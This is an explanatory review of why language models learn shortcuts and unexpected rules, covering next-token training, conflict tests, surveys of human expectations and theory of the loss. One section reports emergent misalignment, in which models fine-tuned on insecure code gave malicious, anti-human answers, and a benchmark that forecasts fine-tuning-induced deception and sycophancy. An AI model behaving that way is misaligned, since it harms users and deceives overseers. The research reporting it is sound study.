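# Why Language Models Learn Different Rules from the Ones People Expect

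## Background: next-token training and what it means to learn a rule

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every piece of text that might come next. Developers train it on trillions of words, repeatedly adjusting it to give a higher probability to the piece that actually came next. Nobody writes the rules of grammar or arithmetic into it. The model acquires during training whatever rules it follows when it adds two numbers, picks a pronoun or answers a question. Researchers who examine these rules often find that they differ from the ones a person would expect, even when both give the same answers.

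In February 2026, Yiqiao Zhong of the University of Wisconsin-Madison asked how models arrive at rules that differ from human expectations. AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, has practical techniques for countering this mismatch, but researchers don't understand well what causes it or how it emerges from training on the next word. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) made a similar complaint in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, writing that when a model misbehaves, developers ask how to train the behaviour away but seldom ask why the model developed it.

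Zhong placed the question within an older debate over whether language models learn rules or match patterns. Enthusiasts hold that the models can do any knowledge work, while sceptics see "stochastic parrots" that remix their training text. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, but the researchers interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) still disagreed about how such models get their answers. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University suspects "approximate retrieval", which lies between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI holds that the model reasons as a human would, and attributes some well-known negative results to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. Tal Linzen, of New York University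 and Google, cares less about whether to call this reasoning than about whether a system applies an algorithm reliably, which experiments can test.

### Training by next-token prediction

A model reads and writes in tokens, units of text that may be a whole word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. Developers fix the vocabulary, the list of possible tokens, before training starts. The larger models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, have a vocabulary of 250,624 entries.

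For every token in the vocabulary the network computes a score $u_i$, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, the software draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. A model that generates each token based on the tokens before it is autoregressive. Autoregressive training, or next-token prediction, means training a model to assign high probability to each token of a text given the tokens before it.

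The network is usually a transformer. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text, weighting some more than others, and then a small feedforward network reworks the vector at each position separately. The last layer's output yields the scores for the next token. These steps all use parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Shattered Compositionality* (Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues, 2026), which Zhong co-wrote, studies arithmetic in small transformers with six layers and about 10.6 million parameters. The largest K2-Horizon model has 61 layers and about 375 billion parameters. Neither design has a component for carrying digits or for making verbs agree with their subjects.

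Training needs a measure of error, and the usual one is the cross-entropy loss. At each position it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Averaged over a text of $T$ predictions it is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_\theta(w_{t+1} \mid w_{1:t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $w_{1:t}$ for the tokens up to position $t$. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If the true next word in the example is "all", the loss at that position is −ln 0.44, or 0.82 nats. If it is "that", the loss is 2.53. A model that is certain of the right token has a loss of zero. Only the probabilities enter the formula, so two models that reach the same probabilities by quite different routes have the same loss.

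Gradient descent then lowers the loss. For each parameter, the training program computes how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly, then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. It repeats this on one batch of text after another. The gradient of the loss with respect to each token's score is the model's probability for that token, minus one if the token is the right one. A prediction that is already right and nearly certain therefore produces almost no change, while an even guess between two tokens, one of them right, gives each score a gradient of size one half. The number example below depends on this difference.

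Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. Researchers can use a series of checkpoints to trace when a behaviour appeared, which they cannot do with the finished model alone. The *K2-Horizon* release includes 380 checkpoints.

The first and largest stage, pretraining, is next-token prediction on general text. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing. Many developers now add mid-training, which *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines as any phase between pretraining and post-training. K2-Horizon's mid-training used the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens that were chosen more carefully. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same cross-entropy loss on demonstrations of good answers, and reinforcement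 learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely. How much post-training adds is debated. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) covers only pretrained models, on the grounds that common post-training methods mostly make a useful answer more likely on the first try and do not fundamentally extend what the model can reason about.

### Rules, shortcuts and accuracy

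In this report, a rule is a mapping from inputs to outputs that a model follows across many cases, including cases not in its training data. The expected rule is the one a person would assume the model has learned, such as the textbook procedure or the behaviour the trainer intended. Accuracy is the share of questions in a particular set that the model answers correctly, and many rules can have the same accuracy.

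*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy problem in image recognition. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller, so the network could solve the task by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by location. Testing it on more pictures of the same sort could not show which rule it had learned. When the researchers moved the objects around, the network's performance fell to chance, so it had learned location. A person would have gone by shape, though nothing in the training pictures favours shape, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder".

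Location is a shortcut here, a simpler rule that agrees with the expected rule on most training data and fails elsewhere. Moving the objects creates a distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it is tested or used on.

The same thing happens in a larger sample of transformers. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Every training string was consistent with two rules. One rule accepts any string with as many opening as closing brackets, and the other also requires the brackets to nest properly. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on fresh strings of the same kind. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 strings that had equal counts but were in the wrong order, of which ")(" is the shortest example. One group of models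 accepted nearly all of them, which showed that they were counting. Another group mostly rejected them, as the nesting rule requires. A third, small group went by the first bracket alone, though they cannot have done this on ordinary strings, where it would have led to low accuracy. Which rule a model learned depended on its depth (no one-layer model learned nesting) and on the random seed, which sets the arbitrary starting point of a training run. These models were classifiers, but 79 autoregressive transformers that Li and colleagues trained to turn English statements into questions split into two groups in much the same way.

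A preference for simple rules does not always favour the intended one. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives a small counterexample. Suppose 01 and 0011 are the only correct strings among all strings of zeros and ones up to four symbols long. A list of those two strings can be a shorter rule than a general one, such as "some zeros followed by equally many ones", but the list fails on longer strings.

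### Which of two numbers is larger?

We can quantify this with a small example in which a model sees two four-digit numbers and must produce ">" or "<". The expected rule is the one children learn, which is to compare the first digits, then the second digits if the first are equal, and so on. Each number is drawn uniformly from 1000 to 9999. The two numbers are equal in only one pair in 9,000, so we ignore ties.

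The first digit of each number is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 9, so the first digits differ in eight pairs out of nine. A model that compares only the first digits gets those pairs right and guesses on the rest. Half its guesses are right, so its accuracy is 8/9 + 1/18, or about 94.4%. Before training, the model gives each symbol a probability of one half, and by the formula above its loss on the answer is ln 2 = 0.693 nats. Once it compares first digits with full confidence, its loss is zero on eight pairs in nine and ln 2 on the ninth, an average of (1/9) ln 2, or about 0.077 nats. The same calculation works for rules that compare more digits.

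| Leading digits compared | Pairs settled | Accuracy, guessing on ties | Average loss on the answer (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 50% | 0.693 |
| 1 | 88.9% | 94.4% | 0.077 |
| 2 | 98.9% | 99.4% | 0.0077 |
| 3 | 99.89% | 99.94% | 0.0008 |
| 4 (the expected rule) | all | 100% | 0 |

The first digit alone removes eight ninths of the loss, and each further digit removes a tenth as much as the one before. The training signal shrinks at the same rate. Once the model has learned to use the first digit, only one pair in nine still pushes it towards the full rule, or about 57 pairs in a batch of 512, the size that Zhao and colleagues use. A pair that only the last digit can decide appears about once every two batches.

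These calculations measure how much each rule would lower the loss. They don't prove that a model will learn the digits in that order or stop at the first, which has to be tested by experiment. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers on this task and saw several of the component skills develop in parallel. How much a rule lowers the loss also depends on the training data. Because evenly drawn pairs seldom share leading digits, they also built a balanced training set, in which equal fifths of the pairs have at least zero, one, two, three or four leading digits in common. On that set, the first digits determine the answer for fewer than 18% of pairs, and the first-digit rule with its best guess on ties is right only about 48% of the time. The correct procedure is the same for both kinds of data, but the first-digit rule lowers the loss far less on the balanced set.

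To find out which rule a trained model follows, we can use a conflict test, a test item on which the expected rule and a shortcut give different answers. Testing more random pairs is less useful, because a model that compares three digits and guesses when they tie has a better than even chance of answering a thousand of them without a mistake. Suppose instead that the model compares only the first digits and answers ">" whenever they tie. The pair 5241 and 5293 is then a conflict test, because the shortcut gives ">" and the full rule gives "<". If the model guesses at random on ties, one pair isn't enough, but a thousand pairs with equal first digits are, because the full rule gets all of them right and the shortcut gets about 500. Zhao and colleagues also test each digit position separately, using pairs that differ at only one position.

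Researchers used the method on language well before current models existed. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested systems that judge whether one sentence follows from another. A system could correctly infer "The actor paid the judge" from "The judge was paid by the actor" by checking that every word of the conclusion occurs in the first sentence. But the same check would wrongly accept that conclusion from "The actor was paid by the judge". In the standard training set, 2,158 examples supported this word-overlap shortcut and 261 contradicted it, a ratio of about eight to one, as in the number example. The paper argued that when a shortcut is right so often, the loss does little to push a model beyond it. All four systems did well on the standard test, but on sentences built to make the shortcuts fail, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases. This is stronger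 evidence that they used shortcuts than a score near 50% would be, because a system that merely lacked the right rule would have been right about half the time. The systems were far weaker than today's and none was autoregressive, but newer models also pass through phases of relying on shortcuts. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026), a language model that had to name the larger of two countries first chose the one more frequent in its training data, then went by position in the question, and compared the countries correctly only late in training.

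A conflict test can distinguish only between rules that the tester thought of. A model that fails may be following the suspected shortcut or another rule that gives the same wrong answers.

### Four candidate causes

A model might learn a rule other than the expected one because the training objective, cross-entropy, scores only the model's probabilities and not the procedure that produces them. The data could also be responsible, since a shortcut may work on most examples and few may contradict it. A third possible cause is the optimizer and the architecture, which may favour some rules over others that fit the data equally well. The best-known proposed bias of this kind is simplicity bias, a tendency to learn simpler functions first. These three causes can easily act together. It is also possible that people were wrong to expect the textbook rule.

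## What people expect a model to have learned

People who complain that a model has learned the wrong rule may have expected any of three things. They may expect it to use the textbook procedure. If it adds two numbers correctly, for example, they assume that it adds the columns from right to left and carries, as children learn to do. They may expect success on one question to carry over to related ones, so that a model that answers chemistry questions well should also know about metabolism. Or they may expect a trained behaviour to stay within its intended scope. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a paper on measuring the side effects of fine-tuning, treats this as the usual assumption: fine-tuning on a narrow task should change how a model performs that task "and little else".

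A model can meet one of these expectations and fail another. In the number example, the model that compares only first digits doesn't use the textbook procedure, but it is right about 94% of the time, so its success on some random pairs is a good guide to its success on others. Researchers can ask people whether a model will get a question right, or whether a training run will have side effects. It is harder to ask about the procedure, because people can expect a right answer without having any procedure in mind.

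### From one question to another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, made the first large measurement of how people carry over their judgements. They call what they measured the human generalization function: a person's belief that a model will answer question $x$ correctly, after seeing how it answered question $x'$. Each respondent first estimated how likely a language model was to get $x$ right. The respondent then saw a model's answer to $x'$ and could revise the estimate. The change in belief is

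$$\Delta(x \mid x', f) = b(x \mid x', f) - b(x \mid f)$$

where $f$ is the model and $b$ the belief, between 0 and 1. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, one made up of exam-style questions and the other of puzzles that its makers chose to be hard for language models. The respondents were paid online workers, who judged 15 pairs each and did not learn which model they were judging.

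In a pilot with randomly chosen pairs, most answers changed nobody's mind, so Vafa and colleagues call the function sparse. To avoid filling the survey with such pairs, they trained BERT, a small, older language model, to predict which pairs would shift beliefs, and drew most of the later questions from the pairs it predicted would do so. The final collection has 18,972 examples, 492 of which are majority verdicts from at least eight people. Because of this selection, it contains far more changed beliefs than ordinary use would produce.

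People's inferences were fairly predictable. BERT predicted who would change their beliefs with an AUC of 0.81, meaning it had an 81% chance of ranking a randomly chosen pair that changed beliefs above one that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5, and a predictor that knew only whether the first answer was right scored 0.60. Wrong answers also had more effect than right ones. On random pairs, BERT put the average chance of a change of mind at 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

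These beliefs matter because people decide what to use a model for. A benchmark averages a model's results over a fixed set of questions. Vafa and colleagues define human-deployed performance instead as

$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\, t(x, f(x))$$

where $t$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $h(x \mid f)$ is the share of the questions put to model $f$ that are question $x$. The share depends on the model, because people choose their questions in the light of what they have seen it do.

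A more capable model can then give a larger share of wrong answers. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the easier single-variable kind. A user who tries the first model may see its limits, ask it only arithmetic questions and get no wrong answers. The same user may see the second model solve multivariable problems and trust it with all three subjects. If the questions are split evenly among them, a third of its answers will be wrong. Vafa and colleagues prove that whenever one model correctly answers every question another does, and neither is always right or always wrong, there is some way of choosing questions that makes the weaker model right more often. The proof doesn't show whether people choose questions that way.

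To find out, they compared the beliefs with the answers of eight real models. The score for one question is

$$\ell_\alpha(y, b) = yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

where $y$ is 1 if the model was right, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on its errors. A user with belief $b$ expects to gain $b$ by relying on the model and $\alpha(1-b)$ by not relying on it, and so relies on it when $b$ is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 1$ this threshold is 50%, and with $\alpha = 99$ it is 99%, which suits a setting where mistakes are costly. Three of the eight models show the pattern (higher is better):

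| Threshold for relying on the model | GPT-4 | Llama-2 (70B) | Alpaca (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.512 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.393 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.384 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.381 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scores best at the 50% threshold and worst at 99%. But the reversal is small, it rests on 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the beliefs are BERT's predictions of what people would think. At the 99% threshold, the score is almost entirely the average disbelief in wrong answers, so GPT-4's 0.379 means that people would have given it a little over a 60% chance of being right on the questions it failed. The figure for Alpaca is about the same. More importantly, people had too much confidence in the wrong answers of every model, even the most capable.

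Some wrong predictions about what a model can do are understandable. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 correctly calculated the marginal propensity to consume, an economic quantity, but got a plain arithmetic expression wrong. It also tracked three people swapping positions in a soccer match but failed on a nearly identical puzzle.

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) offers an explanation for such mismatches. It argues that people generalize by meaning, whereas similarity between strings of tokens better predicts what a language model will do. For instance, most language models have treated "good" and "bad" as very similar, although they are opposites. This explanation fits the economics example better than the soccer one, where the model failed even though the wording hardly changed.

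These models are all obsolete now, and the respondents had much less experience with chatbots than people have today, so the size of the mismatch in 2024 is a poor guide to its size now. Vafa and colleagues expected the generalization function to change as people came to understand the models better, and recommended repeating the survey over time.

### Whether experts predict better

Even researchers who train models can misjudge how broadly a trained behaviour will generalise. In the best-known case, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) reported in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects, an effect they named emergent misalignment. They found it by accident while testing whether models can describe their own behaviour. Owain Evans, the paper's senior author,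 told the podcast AXRP (2025) that no theory had led the group to look for it.

Before publishing, the group surveyed researchers who did not know the results. Each researcher read a long list of possible experimental outcomes, which mixed the real ones with other plausible ones, and judged how surprising each would be. According to Evans, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

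It was wise to survey people before they saw the result, since many said afterwards that they had expected it. One commentator, Colin Fraser, had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others, but was still surprised. The referees whose reports *Nature* published with the paper disagreed about how surprising the result was. One called the jump from insecure code to misanthropy "very surprising". Another was not surprised, because earlier work had found a single direction in a model's internal activity that controls refusals, so narrow training could plausibly switch refusals off everywhere. Betley and colleagues replied that a model that stops refusing harmful requests is different from one that volunteers harm in response to harmless requests, and that the two kinds had behaved differently in their tests. Both referees had read the results before giving an opinion,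 so the survey is better evidence of what experts expected. However, it collected ratings of surprise, not probabilities, and it can't show how well the same people predict fine-tuning results in general.

Expecting fine-tuning to have a narrow effect is often right, too. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of over 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would noticeably increase a given fault, such as deception or sycophancy. The fault increased in about 22% of the test cases, so always answering "no" would be right about 78% of the time but would miss every increase.

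The forecasters in that study are AI systems, and the leading ones did little better than guessing when asked only for a forecast. The best had an AUC of 0.65. Models asked to predict the effects of their own fine-tuning did worse than chance. But a system reached 0.80 by combining a close reading of the dataset with the model's behaviour before fine-tuning and a record of which faults had followed earlier fine-tuning runs. Most of the useful information was in the dataset, particularly in how broadly its examples pushed the model towards misbehaviour. Chen and colleagues measured the faults with multiple-choice questions, which may not match how a model behaves in open conversation.

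The nearest comparable figures for human experts come from Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They recruited 25 language-processing researchers and showed them pairs of competing research ideas, asking which had done better on a set of benchmarks. Panels of five judged 45 pairs in their own areas, and the majority was right on 22 of them (48.9%). Counting only the best expert on each topic, chosen with the answers known, raised this to 60.0%. Individual experts agreed with their panel's majority 75% of the time, but random guessing would produce about 69% agreement, so the experts hardly shared an intuition. A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs got 64.4%. These numbers are rough because there were only 45 pairs, and predicting which method wins is a different task from predicting how a trained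 behaviour will spread. Still, in both studies a record of past results was more useful than general expertise.

Experts in other fields also have trouble predicting results. In *SciPredict* (2026), experts in the natural sciences predicted only about 20% of experimental outcomes correctly. But they could judge which of their predictions were reliable. Their accuracy was 80% on the questions they thought most predictable and 5% on those they thought impossible to predict. Wen and colleagues asked AI researchers for a choice and a reason but not a level of confidence, so we can't tell from their survey whether AI researchers can judge this too.

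### Whether the expectation is at fault

Perhaps the models are behaving reasonably and people expect the wrong thing. The formula for human-deployed performance gives this some support, because it includes people's choice of questions as well as the model's answers. Users with more accurate beliefs about the model would therefore get better results from it, even if the model stayed the same.

The textbook expectation may also rest on a bad comparison. Children mostly learn column addition because a teacher shows them the steps, while a model in pretraining has to infer the rule from text that may rarely explain them. People who have to infer a rule from examples also take shortcuts. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 207 people sort pictures of bugs into "good" and "bad", learning only from feedback on each answer. The eight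 kinds of bug differed in body pattern, antennae and wings. Judging by a single feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for only six of the eight kinds.

People who saw the bugs in a random mix tended to learn the simple rule first. In the first round, they classified the exceptions correctly only 44% of the time. The exceptions work as a conflict test, so a score below 50% suggests that people were applying the simple rule to them. By the third of five rounds, 47.6% were following the simple rule alone and 25.4% had also learned the exceptions. At the end, 30.2% still used the simple rule alone.

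The order of the examples made a large difference, although everyone saw each bug equally often overall. When the exceptions were absent at first and became more common later, 65.3% of people finished with the full rule, compared with 44.4% when the examples were randomly mixed and 19.4% when the order was reversed. In a second experiment with 1,027 people, those who had first practised a one-feature rule on other bugs stuck to the simple rule more than those who had first practised a two-feature rule.

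Rubruck and colleagues also trained small two-layer networks, giving each one the exact sequence that one participant had seen. For a time, all 63 networks trained on the random mix got the exceptions wrong more often than chance. Some of the resemblance to people is deliberate, because the researchers chose the networks' learning rate and noise to match human accuracy. But putting the exceptions later helped the networks learn them in 34 of the 35 settings the researchers tried.

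People therefore have a simplicity bias too, and we shouldn't expect either people or models to go straight to the full rule. This is a weaker defence of a finished language model that still relies on a shortcut, because the participants had only 240 examples and the model may have had millions. Networks that learn eight kinds of bug also provide little evidence about how long a shortcut lasts in a model trained on trillions of tokens.

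People may also expect a model both to reason correctly and to reason as they do, and these expectations can conflict. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. They scored various models by the negative log probability each gave to people's actual responses, the same measure used as the training loss. In almost every comparison, a model that had only been pretrained predicted people better than its post-trained version did. The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason step by step. These effects are small, but for instruction-following models in the Qwen family the gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the pretrained models became better at predicting people.

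The gap was widest in experiments on language and on reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that pretrained models pick up human heuristics and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. If so, post-training can make a model's answers more correct but less like those of its users, and someone who predicts a chatbot's mistakes by imagining a person's will be less accurate. This isn't inevitable, since Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human responses, became better at predicting people's responses even in experiments unlike those it was trained on. These findings are all about responses, so a model could closely match people's answers and still reach them by a different procedure.

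Surveys of expectations record what people believed, and comparing those beliefs with the model's answers shows where people were wrong, but not why the model learned its rule. Llama-2's failure on the second soccer puzzle would have surprised people just as much whether it came from the training objective, a shortage of such puzzles in the training text, or a tendency of gradient descent to find some simpler rule. To separate these causes, researchers have to work out what the training rewards, or change one part of the training and see whether the rule changes.

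## Theory of the objective: what next-token prediction rewards

We can work out part of what training rewards on paper. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(w_t\mid w_{1:t-1})$$

For any distribution of texts, some next-token predictor could reproduce it exactly, as Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) note in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. This includes stories whose authors decided on the ending first, so writing one token at a time doesn't in itself rule out planning.

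Now take a single context $c$, meaning the text so far. Let $p(w\mid c)$ be the true probability that token $w$ comes next, and $q(w\mid c)$ the model's probability. The average loss in that context splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_w p(w\mid c)\ln q(w\mid c)=\underbrace{-\sum_w p(w\mid c)\ln p(w\mid c)}_{\text{entropy }H(p)}+\underbrace{\sum_w p(w\mid c)\ln\frac{p(w\mid c)}{q(w\mid c)}}_{\text{KL divergence}}$$

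The entropy is the uncertainty in the text itself, which no model can reduce. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative and is zero only when the two match. The best possible predictor therefore gives each token the same probability of following a context as it has in the source of the training text.

In the example of comparing two numbers, the correct answer is certain, so the entropy is zero and all of the first-digit model's 0.077 nats is divergence. Ordinary text has entropy above zero, and the objective rewards predicting what people write, even when it is false. Suppose that 70% of the texts that raise some question go on to give the right answer and 30% give a popular wrong one. A model that copies these proportions has a loss of 0.61 nats, while a model that gives the right answer a probability of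 0.99 and the wrong one 0.01 has a loss of 1.39 nats.

The total loss is an average over contexts, weighted by how often each occurs:

$$L=\sum_c P(c)\,\big[H(p(\cdot\mid c))+\mathrm{KL}(p(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid c))\big]$$

A context that never occurs has a weight of zero, so the model can do anything at all there without changing its loss.

### Inputs that never occur

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that this gap matters for understanding language models. Statisticians call a model non-identifiable when even unlimited data can't distinguish it from other models. The paper's main example is a toy language in which every string is a run of a's followed by equally many b's, such as ab or aabb. Each string obeys two rules: it has as many a's as b's, and all the a's come before the b's. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in training.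 A model could still follow the first rule by adding "bb", or it could do something else, and its loss would be the same either way.

Reizinger and colleagues trained a transformer on this language and gave it broken prompts of eight symbols. It balanced the counts 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 runs, whereas an untrained model never did. They then trained two more models with an extra loss term, which encouraged balancing on such prompts in one model and discouraged it in the other. All three trained models reached the same minimal loss on ordinary test strings but balanced the counts at very different rates. Since the loss can't explain the 43.7%, they attribute it to inductive bias, the learner's preference among rules that fit equally well.

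Training loss doesn't constrain a model's predictions in contexts that never occur, and it barely constrains them in contexts that are merely rare. The rare contexts matter because hardly any string is strictly impossible on the internet. Suppose that one prediction in a million is of a certain kind, and that the model gives the right token a probability of 1% when it should be certain. Its loss is 4.6 nats on each such prediction, but this adds less than 0.000005 nats to its average loss.

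In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Reizinger and colleagues prove that, for one family of training distributions, an ideal predictor has this ability but another predictor with almost the same loss lacks it. The two predictors give different answers only on long prompts, which are so improbable that the difference barely affects the loss. The proof shows that such a predictor exists, not that training would find it. Real language models do learn in context, so low loss can't fully explain why.

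### Common answers and imperfect predictors

Even on inputs that do occur, a model that is slightly wrong tends to be wrong in a particular direction. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, derive this from Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input})\propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

The first factor on the right is how well the input fits a candidate answer, and the second, the prior, is how common that answer is in text. Some tasks have only one possible answer. In a shift cipher, for example, the sender moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so only one message fits the coded text. Every other message has a fit of zero, so the prior shouldn't matter. But a trained network's estimates are rarely that exact, and the softmax never gives a token a probability of zero. Several candidates therefore keep some probability,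 and the prior helps determine which is most likely.

Counting letters is a simple numerical example. In one of the paper's tests, GPT-4 answered 30 both for a string of 30 letters and for a string of 29, and the number 30 is much more common in text than 29. Suppose 30 is four times as common, and the model's estimate of the length is decent but imprecise, giving the true count a fit of 0.6 and the other count 0.3.

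| True count | Fit × prior for 29 | Fit × prior for 30 | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 | 89% |
| 29 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 | 33% |

The model distinguishes both lengths with equal accuracy, yet it will usually get one right and the other wrong. It gives the common answer whenever that answer's advantage in frequency is larger than the rare answer's advantage in fit. If the fit improves to 0.95 for the correct length and 0.05 for the other, the model's probability of correctly answering 29 rises to 83%. With perfect discrimination, the prior has no effect.

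Giving the more common answer a higher probability also lowers the loss. If a model can't tell the two lengths apart at all, and 30 is right four times out of five, then assigning 30 a probability of 0.8 gives an average loss of 0.50 nats, compared with 0.69 for an even split. This is the best prediction available to a model that can't count reliably, though a person who expects the model to count would call it a bias.

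McCoy and colleagues describe the problem that pretraining sets, without claiming that a language model actually computes a fit and a prior. They leave later training stages aside. They predict that rare answers will be harder than common ones, but not impossible. They also expect the probability of the input to matter less than that of the output, because the model has simply had less practice with a rare input, while it is also less likely to choose a rare output when in doubt. Their tests on deployed models fit the main prediction. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the message was a probable sentence and 13% of the time when it was improbable.

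### When training reveals part of the answer

During training, the model predicts each token of an answer from the correct tokens before it, even if it would have written different ones. Researchers call this teacher forcing. When the trained model writes an answer, the earlier tokens in that answer are the ones it wrote itself.

A familiar criticism of language models is that mistakes accumulate as they write. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer has about an 87% chance of containing a mistake. Bachmann and Nagarajan consider this a less fundamental problem, because the model may have learned a good plan and failed only to carry it out, and extra software could detect the mistake and backtrack. They worry more that teacher forcing could prevent a model from learning the plan in the first place.

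Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a path-finding task in which several separate paths lead out from a start node, and the model has to write the one that ends at a given goal. Suppose the start is 7, the goal is 8, and the paths are 7→3→12→5 and 7→9→4→8. The prompt lists the links in random order, with new random labels for every graph. The answer is 7, 9, 4, 8. To choose 9 over 3, the model has to trace the path back from 8. But once it has seen the 9, it only needs to find the one link leading out of 9, and then the one leading out of 4. They call this look-up the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

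A model that looks up the later nodes and guesses the first has no loss on the later nodes and a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, on the first. The correct rule has no loss on any node, so the objective favours it here, unlike in the toy language of a's and b's, but the rule is hard to learn. Once the model has learned the cheat, the later nodes produce almost no gradient, so it has to learn the whole backward search from the first node alone. A search that is right in all but one step still gives an arbitrary answer, so the loss doesn't show whether the model is getting closer. Bachmann and Nagarajan show that, under some simplifying assumptions, the time needed to find the right procedure grows exponentially with the number of steps.

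The experiments trained two transformers and Mamba, a different architecture, on 200,000 graphs. The models fitted the training data perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than picking a path at random. When given a random first step, most of the models followed that path to its end nearly every time, as they would if they had learned the cheat. The same networks did far better when trained to write the path backwards from the goal, so they were able to learn the task. Hiding the revealed answer during training also worked on some of the easier graphs, but on most graphs the models then couldn't fit the training data.

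Bachmann and Nagarajan conjectured, but did not test, that the same problem would affect stories, since an author may have to plan a backstory before writing the conflict that depends on it. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, disputes the conjecture, having found that ordinary left-to-right transformers can learn small versions of the task after minor changes to the training. These include mixing paths of different lengths and sometimes naming a node in the middle of the path as the goal. Both changes leave the cheat available, so it can't be the only cause of the failure. Frydenlund argues that the changes give the model shorter searches from which it can build up to the long one. But none of the fixes kept working as the graphs grew, and Frydenlund leaves open why the shorter searches are necessary.

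Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, separated the effect of the cheat from other difficulties. On graphs with two paths, next-token training stayed at 50% accuracy at every amount of data they tried, while training the model to predict one extra token ahead raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 examples. They then used trees that branch at every step, where seeing the previous node doesn't determine the next one. There, next-token training improved with more data and larger models, but it was still less accurate than multi-token prediction in most settings. The cheat therefore explains why accuracy stayed at 50% on the two-path graphs, but not the whole gap between the two methods. Multi-token prediction can also fail. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that it did so on a graph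 with five longer paths, which a model trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved perfectly.

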